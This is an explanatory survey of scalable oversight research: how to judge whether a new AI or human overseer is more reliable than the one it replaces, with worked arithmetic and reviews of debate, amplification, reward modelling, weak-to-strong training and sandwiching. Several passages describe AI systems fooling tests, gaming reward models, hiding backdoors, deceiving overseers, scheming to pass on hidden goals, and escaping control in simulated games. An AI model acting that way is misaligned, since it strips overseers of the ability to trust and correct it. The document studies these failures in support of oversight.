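# Scalable oversight and judging whether a new overseer is more reliable than the one it replaces

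## What does it mean for one overseer to be more reliable than another?

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues defined it as the problem of making good use of limited human oversight when training AI models. By 2022 Bowman and colleagues had shifted the focus from limited human time to ability, describing systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives both definitions and reports no documented case of a leading AI developer using such methods in production. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the aim as having a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one.

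Most scalable oversight methods either give the supervisor help from an AI system or use an AI system as the judge, and AI systems go out of date quickly. Each time a new supervisor replaces an old one, someone has to determine whether it judges more reliably or only differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists a closely related problem as a core research gap. Nobody has verified that the AI systems doing the overseeing are themselves aligned (that they pursue the aims their developers intend), while AI companies increasingly rely on them in their own research.

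### What an overseer does, and why developers replace it

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns broad knowledge from billions or trillions of examples of text and other data (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A model with only this training is a poor assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a large pre-trained model that had to continue a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then continued with fragments of unrelated web text. A model with further training answered in two sentences and stopped.

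Much of that further training uses feedback. Lambert describes the classic method in three steps. Developers first train the model to follow instructions. Then they collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers get higher ratings from the reward model. An AI judge, a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other systems, can replace either the people or the reward model.

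An overseer is a person, with or without AI help, or an AI system whose verdicts developers use to train, approve or stop another AI system. The people comparing answers, the AI judge, and an engineer who decides whether to deploy a finished system are all overseers.

An overseer's mistakes do more harm when its judgements are used to train a model than when they are only used to test one. Lambert calls the reward signal at best a proxy for what developers want, and warns of over-optimisation, where the model keeps getting better at the proxy after it has stopped getting better at the real task. If reviewers tend to be swayed by a confident tone, training will make the model sound more confident. For some tasks, a program can check the work by running the code or comparing the final number in a maths problem with the known answer. An overseer's judgement matters most where no such program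 exists, which is also where it is hard to find out how good that judgement is.

An overseer can change because new staff replace the old, because the same staff get a better AI assistant, or because the overseer is an AI judge and its maker releases a newer model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) describes automated pipelines that use an AI judge to score research proposals. When a newer version of the judge comes out, the instructions and pass mark stay the same, and everyone assumes the new version is an upgrade. The overseer that takes over is called the successor, and the one it replaces is called the predecessor.

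### Four things that can change at once

An overseer might review patches (small changes to a program) from an AI system and judge whether each is fit to merge. If its successor gives different verdicts on some of them, at least four things may have changed.

One measure of reliability is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the ground truth. The ground truth is the correct verdict on an item, and it must come from a source independent of the overseers being compared. For a software patch, establishing it might take months of running the program and watching what breaks. Ground truth for AI outputs will often be no firmer than it is in medical testing, which has had this problem for longer. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) uses the term "reference standard" for the best available method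 of telling who has a condition, and states that opinion and practice in the profession decide which method that is.

Reliability here means how often an overseer's verdicts are correct *on the cases that matter*. It is related to accuracy, but average accuracy over all cases can be a poor measure of it. Many statisticians use "reliability" to mean only repeatability.

Repeatability, better called consistency, means that the overseer gives the same verdict when it sees the same item again. Poor consistency limits accuracy. If an overseer contradicts itself on 10% of yes/no items, one of its two verdicts on each of those items is wrong, so its accuracy over both rounds cannot average more than 95%. Good consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since an overseer that approves every patch is perfectly consistent. In a comparison, consistency provides a baseline for noise. When Zhang and Yang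 gave the same AI judges the same prompts again, agreement between the runs was 0.86 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. If a new version's verdicts differ from the old version's by no more than this variation between runs, the overseer may not have changed at all.

Strictness is how good an item must be before the overseer accepts it. A stricter successor accepts fewer bad patches and rejects more good ones. Whether it is more accurate depends on which of these two mistakes its predecessor made more often.

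The last difference is in the overseer's standard, meaning what it counts as good. Zhang and Yang separate this from strictness by modeling a judge's score for an item as *g*(*w·z* + *b*), where *z* is the judge's assessments on separate criteria (soundness, evidence, novelty), *w* is the weight on each criterion, *b* is an offset applied to every item, and *g* converts the total into a reported score. If only strictness changes, *b* moves and all items shift together. They keep their order, so a conversion table can turn old scores into new ones. If the standard changes, *w* moves and two items can trade places. No conversion table will help then, because items with the same old score may now have different new ones. If *g* goes flat, the judge gives nearly every item the same score.

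The model is an idealisation, and Zhang and Yang acknowledge that scores can show which kind of change took place but not which criteria gained weight. The formula also gives both judges the same *z*, so it cannot represent a successor noticing a flaw its predecessor missed, which is the improvement one would most hope for. Zhang and Yang address differences in knowledge in a separate experiment, in which both judges receive the same facts.

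When a score moves after a swap of judges, the new judge may be more capable, biased in another direction, or weak on a different part of the test. The cause may also lie outside the judge, in the software that reads its replies. The change in score alone doesn't show which of these explanations is right, a problem that Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) call "evaluator-replacement ambiguity" in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. In one of their experiments, judges debated over several rounds, and the program counted an unreadable first reply as a vote for answer A without recording that it had done so. The verdicts shifted a lot during debate, but the shift could have come from this flaw, so Yang and colleagues declined to attribute it to the debate.

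### When the rules change on purpose

Suppose the company decides that from March no patch may be accepted without tests. The predecessor used to accept untested patches, and the successor rejects them. Both are right under the rule in force at the time. The people entitled to set the standard changed it, which changed the ground truth, so the disagreement is neither an improvement nor drift. Drift is a change in an overseer's verdicts, over time or across versions, that does not bring them closer to the ground truth. A fair comparison holds both overseers to the same rule, old or new. Whether the new rule is better depends on what the company wants, which can't be determined by measuring the overseers' accuracy.

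The same verdicts are drift if nobody changed the rule and the successor rejects untested patches because it happens to give tests more weight. The two cases differ in who decided to reject those patches, and evaluators can tell them apart only if someone wrote the rule down beforehand.

It can be unclear whether a new overseer is departing from the standard or applying it better. Suppose the written rule is "the patch passes the tests", and the new overseer starts rejecting patches that pass only because the AI system wrote special code to fool the tests. This departs from the literal rule, but it is better judgement given what the rule was obviously meant to require. A more capable overseer will probably produce many cases like this, and someone has to settle what the standard was before counting them for or against the overseer.

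### Right on 90%, different on 12%

Suppose there is one fixed standard and every verdict is yes or no. The predecessor is right on 90% of items, and the successor disagrees with it on 12%. How accurate is the successor?

With only two possible verdicts, exactly one side is right in each disagreement. So, counting everything as a share of all items:

new accuracy = old accuracy + (disagreements where the old was wrong) − (disagreements where the old was right)

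The predecessor is wrong on only 10% of items, so at most 10 of the 12 points can be corrections. The remaining 2 must be new mistakes, which gives 90 + 10 − 2 = 98%. At the other extreme the predecessor was right every time they differed, and the successor manages 90 + 0 − 12 = 78%. It breaks even if it wins half the disagreements. Per 1,000 items:

| Old verdicts corrected | New mistakes | Successor's true accuracy | Successor's score with the predecessor's verdicts as answer key |
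|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 78% | 88% |
| 60 | 60 | 90% | 88% |
| 80 | 40 | 94% | 88% |
| 100 | 20 | 98% | 88% |

The rate of agreement is the same in every row, so it can't be used to tell which row is true. The last column gives the successor's score when correct answers are scarce and the tester grades against the predecessor's verdicts instead. The successor scores 88% whatever its true accuracy. Even if that accuracy were 98%, it would look slightly worse than the predecessor, and a flawless successor would score 90%. Only an exact copy of the predecessor, including its mistakes, would score 100%. The same is true of human verdicts if the predecessor was human.

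The FDA guidance makes the same point about medical tests. A new test that is better than the old one will agree poorly with it, but so will a bad new test if the old one is fairly accurate. The guidance adds: "There is no statistical solution to determining which scenario is the true situation." In an illustrative table of 220 patients whose true condition is known, the two tests disagree on 9 patients, and the new one is right on 8 of them. The old test is right on 205 patients in all, so the formula gives 205 + 8 − 1 = 212 for the new one, an increase from 93.2% to 96.4%. The tests agree on the other 211 patients, but both are wrong on 7 of those.

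Both tests make those 7 errors, so the errors don't affect the difference in accuracy between them. Someone who could settle the 9 disagreements would learn that difference for these patients, but not how accurate either test is. The FDA warns against applying such a result to a population with a different share of sick people.

An evaluator that cannot settle the disagreements between predecessor and successor cannot tell improvement from drift. If it guesses, it will decide half of them for each side on average and report 90%, which means no change, whether the true figure is 78% or 98%. If it has the same blind spots as the predecessor, it will side with the predecessor too often and may report a decline when the successor has improved. The problem is worst when the successor is more capable than the evaluator, because the disagreements are then likely to include the items the evaluator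 finds hardest.

The 12% figure is also too small to mean anything by itself. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, trained the same image-recognition network twice, changing only the random starting point. Both versions were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. They report that replacing one version with the other would change the results for 5.2% of all images from right to wrong, which they call "negative flips", with no gain in accuracy. That was an older kind of system and a different task, but we should still expect two equally good models to disagree a fair amount.

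### A better average and worse verdicts where they count

Even a correct accuracy figure can mislead. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 patches in the 94% row of the table would open a security hole and the other 980 are routine.

| Correct verdicts | Predecessor | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Routine patches (980) | 882 | 930 |
| Patches with a security hole (20) | 18 | 10 |
| All patches (1,000) | 900 (90%) | 940 (94%) |

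The successor is four points more accurate, but it lets through 10 holes instead of 2. It makes 48 fewer routine mistakes and 8 more dangerous ones, so the replacement does more harm than good if a missed hole is more than six times as bad as a routine mistake. If a missed hole is a hundred times as bad, the total harm rises from the equivalent of 298 routine mistakes to 1,050. This successor is less reliable than its predecessor on the cases that matter, and a spot check of 100 random patches would most likely not show this, because only about two of them would contain holes.

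A high overall agreement rate can likewise hide frequent disagreement on rare cases. In another of the FDA's illustrations, a new test agrees with the old one on 96.5% of 572 patients, but on only 40 of the 59 (67.8%) whom the old test called positive. The mix of cases can also change these figures when neither test has changed. In the guidance's 220-patient example, making the condition rarer by quadrupling the number of healthy patients raises overall agreement from 95.9% to 97.5% but lowers agreement on the old test's positives from 90.9% to 76.8%.

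Updated language models do fail on some problems their predecessors solved, even when their average scores rise. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates within families of small open models, with average gains of 4 to 20 percentage points. On a standard set of programming problems, the old versions had solved 43 to 125 of those that counted, depending on the pair, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of these. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, found rates of negative flips, where the new version does worse than the old one, above 60% for some combinations of update and task, though on tasks with a continuous score even a tiny drop counts as a flip. Flips were more common where the overall gain was smaller. These models were answering questions rather than judging answers, but an AI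 judge is also a language model, and its verdicts can flip too.

The old model's confidence can help a tester find the items an update breaks, but how much it helps depends on the test. Sheng and Lu measured how often a broken item had lower confidence under the old model than an item that survived the update, where chance would give 50%. On one multiple-choice test the figure was 74% to 84%, which is high enough to be useful. On the programming problems it was 44% to 64%, and for most of the pairs it was little better than chance.

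## Why do oversight proposals need each overseer to improve on the last?

A developer who fears that a new overseer will get wrong what the old one got right can keep the old one, but only while it can still judge the systems it supervises. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of an AI assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably tell whether that code is safe to run.

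As the supervised systems become more capable, the overseer has to become more capable too, and the main proposals use AI to improve it. Each overseer helps make or train its successor, so an error introduced at one replacement can carry over to every later overseer.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argue that complete trust in an AI system is impossible, and that developers only need to be confident that their new systems are more aligned than their current ones. Meeting this standard requires a trustworthy comparison between each new system and its predecessor.

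### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts with a human expert who can't answer a hard question alone but can split it into easier ones. To compare two designs for a public transit system, the expert might ask how useful each would be, what each would cost and what could go wrong. Several copies of an AI system answer these subquestions, and the expert combines the answers. The expert and the copies together form the amplified system.

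A new AI system then learns to predict the amplified system's answers, so it can give them without the expert or the splitting. Researchers call this step distillation. The new system replaces the old copies as the expert's assistants, and the cycle repeats. At first the AI system answers at random, so the expert is effectively working alone, but later the expert mostly coordinates the assistants.

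So the next overseer is the same expert with better assistants. Amplification has to raise reliability, and distillation has to preserve most of the gain. Christiano and colleagues' key assumption is that a person can coordinate several copies of an assistant to do better than one copy. The copies don't have to be efficient, because the amplified system is still worth learning from if ten of them together do 10% better than one. Nothing outside the process checks either step, because what counts as a good answer is only implicit in how the expert combines the parts. To save the expert's time, another model learns to imitate how the expert splits questions and combines answers, and so partly replaces the expert.

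The experiments did have an outside check, because they used five kinds of mathematical puzzle with known answers. One puzzle gives a rule σ for shuffling 64 items and asks where item *x* ends up after *k* shuffles. Two shorter questions answer a longer one:

σ²ᵏ(*x*) = σᵏ(σᵏ(*x*))

To find the result of 16 shuffles, the system asks where the item is after 8, then where an item in that position goes after 8 more. A hand-written program played the expert. The AI system learned the puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of splitting questions and combining answers, while training on the correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show whether people can split up real tasks.

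Some reliability was lost even here. The trained system was always less accurate than the amplified system it imitated. The amplified system was slightly less accurate on each level of questions than the trained system was on the level below, because one deep answer depends on several shallower ones.

To see how this could build up, suppose distillation spoils a made-up 1% of the answers at every level, and errors never cancel out. Answers about 2 or 3 shuffles are then right 99% of the time. An answer about 4 to 7 shuffles needs two of those to be right and must not be spoiled by another distillation, so it is right 0.99³, or 97%, of the time. Accuracy falls to 93% and 86% at the next two levels, and to 73% for 32 to 63 shuffles.

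### Combining copies to offset errors

Christiano had worried about this loss since at least 2016. If ten copies each have a 1% chance of going badly wrong, and one bad copy spoils the result, the combination fails almost 10% of the time. After a few rounds, it would nearly always fail. He proposed following each increase in ability with a separate step, reliability amplification, which combines several copies so that they fail less often together than one does alone.

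In the simplest version, three copies discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for all the proposals it approves of, and the group picks at random among those with the most votes. Suppose again that each copy goes wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. Two or more copies will go wrong in about 0.03% of cases, and the group will probably choose a bad action in those. Exactly one will go wrong in about 2.9% of cases. If the group picked at random among all three proposals in those cases, it would choose the bad one a third of the time, and the overall failure rate would be about 1%, the same as for a single copy. The group therefore does better than a single copy only if the two good copies recognise good proposals more often than chance. If they always did, the failure rate would drop to about 0.03%.

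This arithmetic fails when the copies make correlated errors, which are mistakes that several overseers make on the same items. Copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to have the same blind spots. If all three are wrong on the same 1% of questions, the vote is wrong on that 1% too. Voting can even increase the error rate. If each copy gets a certain kind of yes/no question wrong 80% of the time, a majority of three will be wrong about 90% of the time, even if the copies err independently within that kind.

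*Diverse Randomized Agents Vote to Win* analyzes a mathematical model developed with teams of Go-playing programs in mind. In this model, a team of copies of one program must keep making a significant number of mistakes, while a diverse team approaches perfection as it grows.

Reliability amplification also needs copies of roughly equal ability, because a bad copy that is much more capable than the good ones could propose something whose flaw they can't see. Copies that spend time criticising one another also have less time for the question itself, so the group loses some ability as it gains reliability. Christiano hoped that capability amplification would more than make up for this loss, and thought that plausible but not certain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the approach, objected in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that an answer to one difficulty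 seemed to make others worse, and that he knew of no concrete set-up in which the whole scheme worked at once.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* describes a later method for combining AI models that has similar limits. Its guarantees require that more than half of the models are good and that the good models' likely outputs overlap. If the outputs don't overlap, the system declines to answer. The method protects against a minority of bad models, but developers still need another way to get the good majority.

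### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues apply the same idea to evaluating work. The user trains a first agent, A₁, with ordinary feedback. A₁ then helps the user evaluate the work of A₂, A₂ helps with A₃, and so on, so each new overseer is the user with the latest assistants. For example, a user training an agent to write fantasy novels would have to read and assess whole books, and assistants from the previous round could help by summarising the plot, following how the characters develop and checking the grammar.

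The proposal assumes that evaluating a result is usually easier than producing it. If so, a less capable assistant can help judge a more capable agent. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail for yes/no questions, and suggest also asking for an explanation, since explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce. This exception matters for oversight because many verdicts are yes or no.

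The user also has to split the evaluation into parts that leave nothing out. If nobody assesses some aspect of the work, the new agent may handle it in any way. One agent could propose how to divide the evaluation while another looks for omissions. With each round, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation and relies more on the assistants.

Leike and colleagues leave open whether small mistakes by one agent cause larger ones in the next, or whether training can dampen them. If developers could bound the errors, they could argue, as in a proof by induction, that every agent in the series is aligned because the first one is and each aligned agent helps to produce another. But a proof by induction must show that this step holds in every case, and developers would at best have measured it for the agents they had already built.

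*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, describes the need to check both whether the reward model is accurate in the situations the agent meets and how well people can use transparency tools, which examine a model's inner workings, to prevent deception by the reward model or the agent.

Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which researchers trained a reward model for an Atari game, froze it, and trained a new agent to get high ratings from it. The ratings rose while the agent's game score collapsed. The failure was easy to see because the game keeps its own score. There would be no such score to check the ratings against if the task were writing a fantasy novel.

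### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. In its example, the question is where to go on vacation. One debater suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to think of the passport problem or its solution, because each debater has a reason to mention what the other left out.

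The debate proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The next overseer is the same judge with more capable debaters, so the honest side has to keep its advantage as both sides get better at arguing. Each debater checks the other's false statements, so the two must be about equally strong. A much stronger debater could tell lies that the other can't refute. Irving and colleagues propose to match their strength by having a model debate a copy of itself.

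In theory, a debate lets a weak judge settle very large problems. Suppose one debater states exactly how many prime numbers there are up to a million. The opponent thinks the number is wrong and asks for separate counts for the two halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too. The opponent picks a half with a wrong count, the first debater splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that the counts add up and whether that number is prime.

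This argument assumes that the judge makes no errors. Irving and colleagues infer that above some level of judging ability, the debaters' own ability is practically the only limit. Experiments are needed to determine whether people are above that level. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, so the honest debater may be unable to change the mind of a judge who starts out believing a falsehood.

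In the paper's experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. When debaters chose which pixels to show, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Later researchers have tested debate with language models on questions with known answers.

In debate, too, a model would eventually replace the human judge. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues propose training a model to predict people's verdicts and letting it judge most debates. They would check the model by having a person judge some of the same debates, which measures its agreement with the human judge rather than its accuracy.

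Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, addressed a different weakness. The original framework could require the honest debater to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which becomes impossible as problems get larger. They designed debates that the honest side can always win with a much smaller, polynomial number of steps, even when the dishonest side may use exponentially many. Their version also covers AI systems that behave partly at random, a case Irving and colleagues had left open. These results make honest debating more practical, but experiments still need to test whether people judge well enough.

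### Weak-to-strong generalisation

The three proposals from 2018 all help the overseer. Burns and colleagues instead let a weak overseer train a stronger model, in the hope that the student will do better than its teacher. The student could then become the next overseer, for example as a reward model or a safety classifier. Burns and colleagues think this can work because a strong pre-trained model has already learned a lot about many tasks, so the weak overseer may only need to indicate which task to do. The risk is that the student learns to predict its teacher's answers, including the mistakes.

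Burns and colleagues tested the idea with small and large language models from the GPT-4 family. They trained a small model on correct answers to make the weak supervisor and had it label new examples. Then they trained a large model on those labels. Finally they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, as a ceiling for what it could do. Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far the student got from the supervisor's level towards the ceiling:

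PGR = (student − weak supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling model 84%, PGR is 12 ÷ 24 = 0.5. A student no better than its supervisor gets 0, and one that reaches the ceiling gets 1. PGR doesn't measure the size of the gap, so scores of 80%, 82% and 84% also give 0.5. Because it compares averages, PGR can also be positive when the student makes new mistakes, as long as it corrects more of the supervisor's mistakes than it adds.

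Most importantly, PGR requires correct answers, both to compute all three scores and to train the ceiling model. Burns and colleagues note that these answers won't be available for superhuman tasks that people can't evaluate. Developers can therefore use PGR to measure how well a training method worked on tasks people can already mark, but not to approve an overseer for tasks people can't mark.

Students did better than their supervisors in almost every test, but how much better depended on the task. On 22 standard language tasks, PGR was often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was close to zero with the weakest supervisors and could exceed 40% when student and supervisor were close in size. The third task was to predict which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, which is what a reward model does. This task was the most like overseeing another AI system and had the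 worst results, with PGR usually about 10% and almost never above 20%.

The students did copy some errors. Their rate of agreement with their supervisors was often higher than the supervisors' accuracy, which is only possible if they shared some mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, accuracy on the preference task often rose early in training and then fell as the student fitted the weak labels more closely. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 percentage points of PGR, but finding that moment requires ground truth, so Burns and colleagues don't count it as a valid method. On the language tasks, rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, improved results. For the largest gap, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

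Burns and colleagues also tested a chain of overseers. On the chess puzzles, they put two models of intermediate size between the weakest and the strongest, and trained each model on labels from the one before. This worked better than having the weakest model train the strongest directly. In preliminary tests, the same approach helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on the preference task. They explain that several small steps worked better in chess because the students recovered much more across small gaps than large ones, which wasn't the case in the other tasks.

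Later studies also found that the supervisor's quality matters a lot. In image recognition, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that performance gap recovered (PGR) fell steadily as the supervisor got weaker relative to the student. *EnsemW2S* (2024) combined several weak supervisors and reported significantly better students.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its teacher by at least the amount by which they disagree. Disagreement alone can't show which of them is right, so the assumptions have to supply that information, and someone would have to check that they hold for the overseers in question.

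### Nested scalable oversight

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often a chain of overseers would succeed. In nested scalable oversight, a trusted AI system oversees a stronger, untrusted one. If that works, the stronger system becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. The paper models each link as a game between the overseer, called the Guard, and the system trying to get past it, called the Houdini.

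They rate the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess, where the difference between two ratings gives the expected result. If *G* is the Guard's rating and *H* is the Houdini's, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and a Guard that is 400 points behind wins one game in eleven, or 9%.

Every model gets separate ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini, because a model may be better at catching deception than at deceiving. Engels and colleagues plot both ratings against the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expect each curve to stay flat until a model can play the game at all, then rise in a straight line, and go flat again once better play is impossible. Whether oversight gets easier or harder as models improve depends on which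 curve rises faster.

| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success across a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after hearing two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious change in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

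Debate looks much better than the other games partly because a judge who flips a coin would be right 50% of the time, whereas random play almost never wins the others.

These figures already assume the best number of steps. A chain can cross the gap in one game or divide it among several models of intermediate ability. For each number of steps from 1 to 20, Engels and colleagues multiply together the Guard's chances of winning each game, because one loss breaks the chain. They then choose the number with the highest product.

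A simple case shows why there is a best number. Suppose both ratings rise by one point for each point of general ability, Guards have a 400-point advantage over Houdinis of equal general ability, and the gap to cross is 800 points.

| Steps | Guard's lead in each game | Chance of winning one game | Chance of winning all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
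| 10 | 320 | 86% | 23% |
| 20 | 360 | 89% | 9% |

Smaller steps make each game easier, but the Guard's lead is always below 400 points, so each extra game still carries a risk of more than 9% that the Guard loses. Four steps are best here. If Guards had no advantage at equal ability, a single step would be best and would succeed only 1% of the time, so splitting the gap helps only when the overseer has that advantage.

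In three of the four games, the Guard's rating rose faster with general ability than the Houdini's. The exception was Backdoor Code, where more capable Houdinis were more likely to write backdoors that worked but were no better at hiding them.

The percentages are rough extrapolations. The models listed in the team's shorter summary, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, have general ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, so no two of them are 400 points apart. According to the summary, success falls to almost nothing at a gap of around 1,000 points, though guessing in Debate would still be right half the time. The experimenters also told the Houdinis to be deceptive, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might behave differently. The calculation assumes that a Houdini that loses its game becomes a trustworthy Guard in the next.

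### Twenty handovers

The same multiplication applies to other chains of overseers. If each handover independently has a 98% chance of preserving reliability, the chance that twenty handovers all do so is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. For a 95% chance over twenty handovers, each one would need to succeed with a probability of about 99.7%. Engels and colleagues give a similar formula for repeated rounds of oversight, in which the chance of keeping control decays exponentially. At a 2% risk per round, it falls to one half after about 34 rounds.

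Failures at different handovers are unlikely to be independent, because one weakness in the testing procedure could let through several bad successors. With a 2% risk of failure at each of twenty handovers, the chance that none fails could be as low as 60%, if no two failures occur in the same chain, or as high as 98%, if either all the handovers fail or none do.

The calculation also assumes that a fault is permanent. Suppose instead that a faulty overseer's successor has some chance *r* of being sound. If the current overseer is sound with probability *P*, the next one is sound with probability 0.98*P* + *r*(1 − *P*).

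| Chance of repair at each handover | Sound after 20 handovers | Sound after 100 handovers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 13% |
| 2% | 72% | 51% |
| 10% | 85% | 83% |
| 50% | 96% | 96% |

If there is any chance of repair, the probability levels off at *r* ÷ (*r* + 0.02) instead of falling to zero. In a long chain, correcting inherited faults can matter more than making each handover slightly safer.

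There is some evidence that successors can improve on their predecessors. Burns and colleagues found that larger student models copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, even though their training rewarded copying. Irving and colleagues suggest a version of debate that uses a new agent at every turn, so that later agents have no reason to defend an earlier agent's lie.

But the chance of repair is probably lowest for the worst faults. If an overseer and its successor share a blind spot, neither will notice the resulting errors. A scheming overseer, meaning one that strategically pursues a hidden objective, might try to pass that objective on to its successor. Repair can also come too late if the faulty overseer has already approved something irreversible. Someone still has to distinguish a repair from a new fault, since both appear as disagreement with the predecessor.

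## How can an overseer be tested where the right answer is known?

A known-answer test consists of items whose correct verdict the experimenters know and the overseers don't. It measures each overseer's accuracy without relying on the other's verdicts, and it makes disagreements between two overseers on those items easy to settle.

Good test items are hard to find because they must be difficult enough to challenge the overseer, but someone must still be sure of the answers. Experimenters have four main ways to get them: testing people who lack an expert's knowledge, putting a judge at a disadvantage, planting errors themselves, and replaying a recorded episode with and without the overseer's intervention.

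### Sandwiching

Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, tests an oversight method on a model that is more capable at some task than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts use the method to try to get reliable work out of the model, without help from experts. Once the non-experts think they have succeeded, experts check the results. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a superhuman model, except that experts can tell them afterwards where they went wrong.

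Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simple version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions for students and professionals. Others came from QuALITY, a reading test with stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes per question. The researchers used the datasets' answer keys in place of the experts.

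| Accuracy | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Published estimate for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The model's help closed 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on the exam questions, and 63% on the reading test. Performance gap recovered is a similar calculation. But on the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, so people who had been slightly underconfident became overconfident. When the group's combined confidence reached its maximum of 99%, its answer was right only 81% of the time.

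These results come from four people per test and 100 questions per condition. Each group had a fifth member, but Bowman and colleagues excluded these two people because they scored 84% and 89% without help, which beat the model, and so didn't count as non-experts. The experimenters also revealed the correct answer after each question. Real overseers of a superhuman model would get no such feedback and would have to work out when their method was reliable enough to use. Bowman and colleagues give this as one of six reasons not to conclude that the method would work for more capable systems. *Confirmation bias* notes that other studies of people working with AI have found that the benefit depends heavily on the task.

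*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to software planning. A user who can't fully specify or check what they want steers a model that writes the requirements for a program. The closer these requirements come to those the model writes under expert supervision, the more successful the method is.

### Weak judges and strong debaters

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human non-experts with weaker language models, which are cheaper and faster to test. The strong model was Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. The judges answered 128 two-option questions from each of nine datasets.

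The judges in the experiment had two kinds of disadvantage. In the reading tasks, the strong model saw an article and the judge saw only the passages it quoted. In the other tasks, the judge had the same information as the strong model but was usually less capable. Each judge answered alone, after a debate, and after *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question that model. The consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

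Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy in every kind of task, but consultancy is a weak baseline because it presents the correct answer only half the time, while debate always does. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) adds that consultancy looks artificially weak when the consultant has to defend an answer it wouldn't endorse.

A harder comparison is with the judge working alone. When the judge couldn't see the article, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, although judges did better still when they could read the article themselves. When the judge had all the information, the results for text questions were mixed:

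| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Worse |

A test that withholds information from the judge can overstate how much debate helps when the judge is less capable than the debaters, which is the problem scalable oversight is meant to solve.

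Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the strong model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which was correct for 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges in consultancy accepted its wrong answers about as often as its right ones. In debate they rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones. On the tasks without a hidden article, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in debate and consultancy, even though it caught many more of the strong model's mistakes in debate.

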